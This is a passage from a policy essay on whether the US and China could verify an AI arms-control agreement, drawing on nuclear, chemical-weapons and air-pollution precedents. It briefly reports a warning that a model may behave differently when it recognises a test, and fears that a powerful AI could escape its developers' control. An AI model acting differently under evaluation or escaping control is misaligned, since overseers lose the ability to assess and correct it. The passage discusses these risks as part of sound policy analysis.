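Vaynman and Volpe would prefer the leading governments and companies to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Rockets provide a precedent. Early American and Soviet military missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe call their proposed group an "AI cartel" and expect companies to join to avoid losing government customers or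 access to markets.

China has complained for decades about small groups of countries setting rules for everyone else. It still joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, so it might join an AI group that gave it a say in the rules. Separating military from civilian hardware would be harder, because the Chinese army would lose convenient access to civilian data centres.

### Why better monitoring can make a deal harder

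It seems obvious that better monitoring should make an agreement easier. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that it can do the opposite. He describes a loop:

- Monitors use AI to analyse whatever data the host provides. Better analysis helps them detect a forbidden training run, but it also lets them infer other things. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.
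- The host worries about what its rival could learn, including from stored data that better software might analyse years later. It therefore shares less.
- With less data, the monitors are less sure that the host is complying.
- Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the host more worried about spying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors need 60% of a data centre's records to catch cheating, and that seeing 75% would reveal the host's military secrets. An agreement is possible at any level in between. If better software then lets monitors detect cheating from 40% of the records but also work out the secrets from 30%, no agreement is possible, because any access sufficient to catch cheating would also reveal the secrets.

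The test ban debate illustrates the last step in the loop. Opponents of a ban could always assume that the other side had found ideal rock, dug a perfect cavity and leaked no gas, and then argue that any remaining chance of a hidden test made the treaty unacceptable. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about secret data centres or training runs split between several sites.

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Cryptography might let a data centre prove that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its data. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work against a determined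 government.

Filterability would address Beijing's objection during the test ban talks that verification could become a cover for espionage. But Chinese engineers would need to help design the system, or Beijing would have little reason to trust it. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's monitoring network. Daley thinks similar work on AI would have to move much faster, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

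Even accurate monitoring of training computation might be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, and some models improve when they use more computation to answer a question after training. A limit on training computation would therefore need regular revision. Monitoring would also have to catch violations during training, because a developer could copy a finished model before anyone responded.

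### Where the comparison may break down

China is too close to the United States in AI to reuse some of its nuclear arguments. It has refused nuclear limits partly because its arsenal was a distant third. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China could hardly ask for deep American cuts first if it were that close. The Soviet Union also became more willing to negotiate nuclear limits after reaching rough parity.

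However, China may be close in model quality and well behind in the number and quality of its chips. A national chip register would then expose a weakness, much as a warhead count once would have. The weaker-party reading could apply to the register even if it no longer applied to AI as a whole.

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies develop most advanced AI. This makes China's nuclear record less relevant and its chemical weapons record more relevant, because Beijing has long experience of making companies declare their activities and admit foreign inspectors. Chinese AI companies already have to register their models with the government. However, their secrets are worth much more than a pesticide factory's, and an inspector might come from the United States, where their main competitors are based.

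American chip controls also affect how Beijing sees any limit on AI. According to a May 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysis, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The analysis says that Washington should reject, as it did in 2024, any deal that offers China chips in return for promises on safety.

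China's most convincing act of export restraint came in 1997, when it gave up lawful nuclear business with Iran in return for access to American reactors. If Washington rules out any similar reward in an AI agreement, it removes the incentive that has worked best. It still has a good reason not to offer advanced chips, because they would help China build the technology the agreement was supposed to limit, whereas power reactors did little for China's bombs.

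Rewarding China with access to foreign chips for keeping an agreement might also stop working. China would have much less to lose by breaking the agreement once its own factories could make equally good chips.

Another problem is the possibility that a lead in AI would last. A country that secretly built 50 extra warheads would gain something, but its rivals could still retaliate. If the first country to build a much more capable AI could stay ahead permanently, the prize for cheating would be far larger. Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of success in each period, that keeping the agreement is worth 10, and that the next period matters as much as this one. The monitors need to be able to catch a project that has not yet succeeded, and the chance they need depends on the prize:

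| Value of success | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 60 | No level is enough |

The United States would face the same temptation to cheat, probably more strongly, since it is ahead. Daley thinks a leader that expected a lasting advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone will gain one, because they expect the main powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. The weapons record can't settle this, since China has never been in a position where cheating might have won it a permanent lead.

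### Evasion that Beijing does not want

Dodge and Hochberg treat evasion by Chinese companies as part of Beijing's plan. But companies and local officials could undermine a treaty even if Beijing meant to keep it.

Chinese ministries write rules, but much of the enforcement falls to local governments, whose leaders gain from growth and investment. Guizhou, a relatively poor province, has built up cloud computing centres, and Anhui is home to iFlytek, a successful AI company. Officials in such places would have good reason to delay an inspection or accept a false declaration. A company might split one large training run into several that each stayed below the limit, or use unrecorded smuggled chips.

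Something similar happened when China tried to clean up its air between 2013 and 2017. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. The situation improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

Beijing may not have known about the ring magnet sale, but it could not plead ignorance about Li Fangwei's exports. With an AI agreement, as with these weapons exports, Beijing's response to a specific complaint would be better evidence of its intentions than the first violation.

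Evasion should be easier to prevent in AI than in air pollution, at least for now, because China has far fewer sites with enough chips to train a leading model than it has chimneys. The central government can also act very quickly against a private company, as it did in 2020 when it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares. Chinese regulators have little independence from the Communist Party, so a treaty that relied on them to resist political pressure would probably fail. The civil nuclear industry is a more realistic precedent, because Chinese agencies supervise the plants under the Party's authority and the IAEA separately checks some of them.

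Foreign inspections might help Beijing learn what its provinces were hiding, although it may not want foreigners to find out at the same time.

### Talk, proof or a verified halt?

People who accept the same history still disagree about what Washington should do. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published *AI Dialogue with China* before the Beijing summit in May 2026. The paper argues for talking but not signing anything. The institute supports crisis communication and voluntary norms, but worries that talks will gradually lead to binding limits that only the United States obeys.

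R Street draws warnings from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. The treaty limited battleships until Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, by which time the other members had planned their navies around the limits. R Street says AI is even harder to regulate, because counting a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) doesn't show how capable it is.

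These examples support R Street's case less than they first appear to. Neither concerns China. The naval treaty seemed to work for about a decade, by R Street's own account, and the BWC had no inspectors, so its failure is also an argument for verification. The point about parameters does not apply to the main proposals, which would count chips and computation. R Street is more convincing when it says that detection would be difficult and that the side that kept its word could lose badly.

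Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants to build verification before there is trust (*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, 2026). She accepts that, from Washington's perspective, a Chinese pledge that nobody else can check offers "scant reassurance", however sincere. She suggests having third parties test models before release and keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She also complains that American safety standards double as industrial policy, protecting some companies and keeping others out of the market.

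Dong's argument contrasts sharply with Beijing's position on nuclear weapons, where officials say openness about intentions matters most. It suggests that a Chinese specialist can argue publicly for outside checks on AI, but it does not commit the government, and her proposals would not limit how powerful a model could be. She also warns that past weapons inspections offer only limited guidance, because developers update models rapidly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

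Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. They fear that an AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
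- Smaller runs would be free of controls.

The proposed limit on training computation is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the maximum. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. They would also hold challenge inspections, protect whistleblowers and ban some kinds of AI research. China has never accepted foreign controls on what its scientists may study.

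Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, and admit that the political will for it does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. China's record suggests that it would refuse most of the later stages, but that record comes from weapons that mainly endangered other people. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a powerful AI could escape their own control, they would have a new reason to accept limits, because a halt would protect them even from their own laboratories. They never had that reason to accept limits on warheads.
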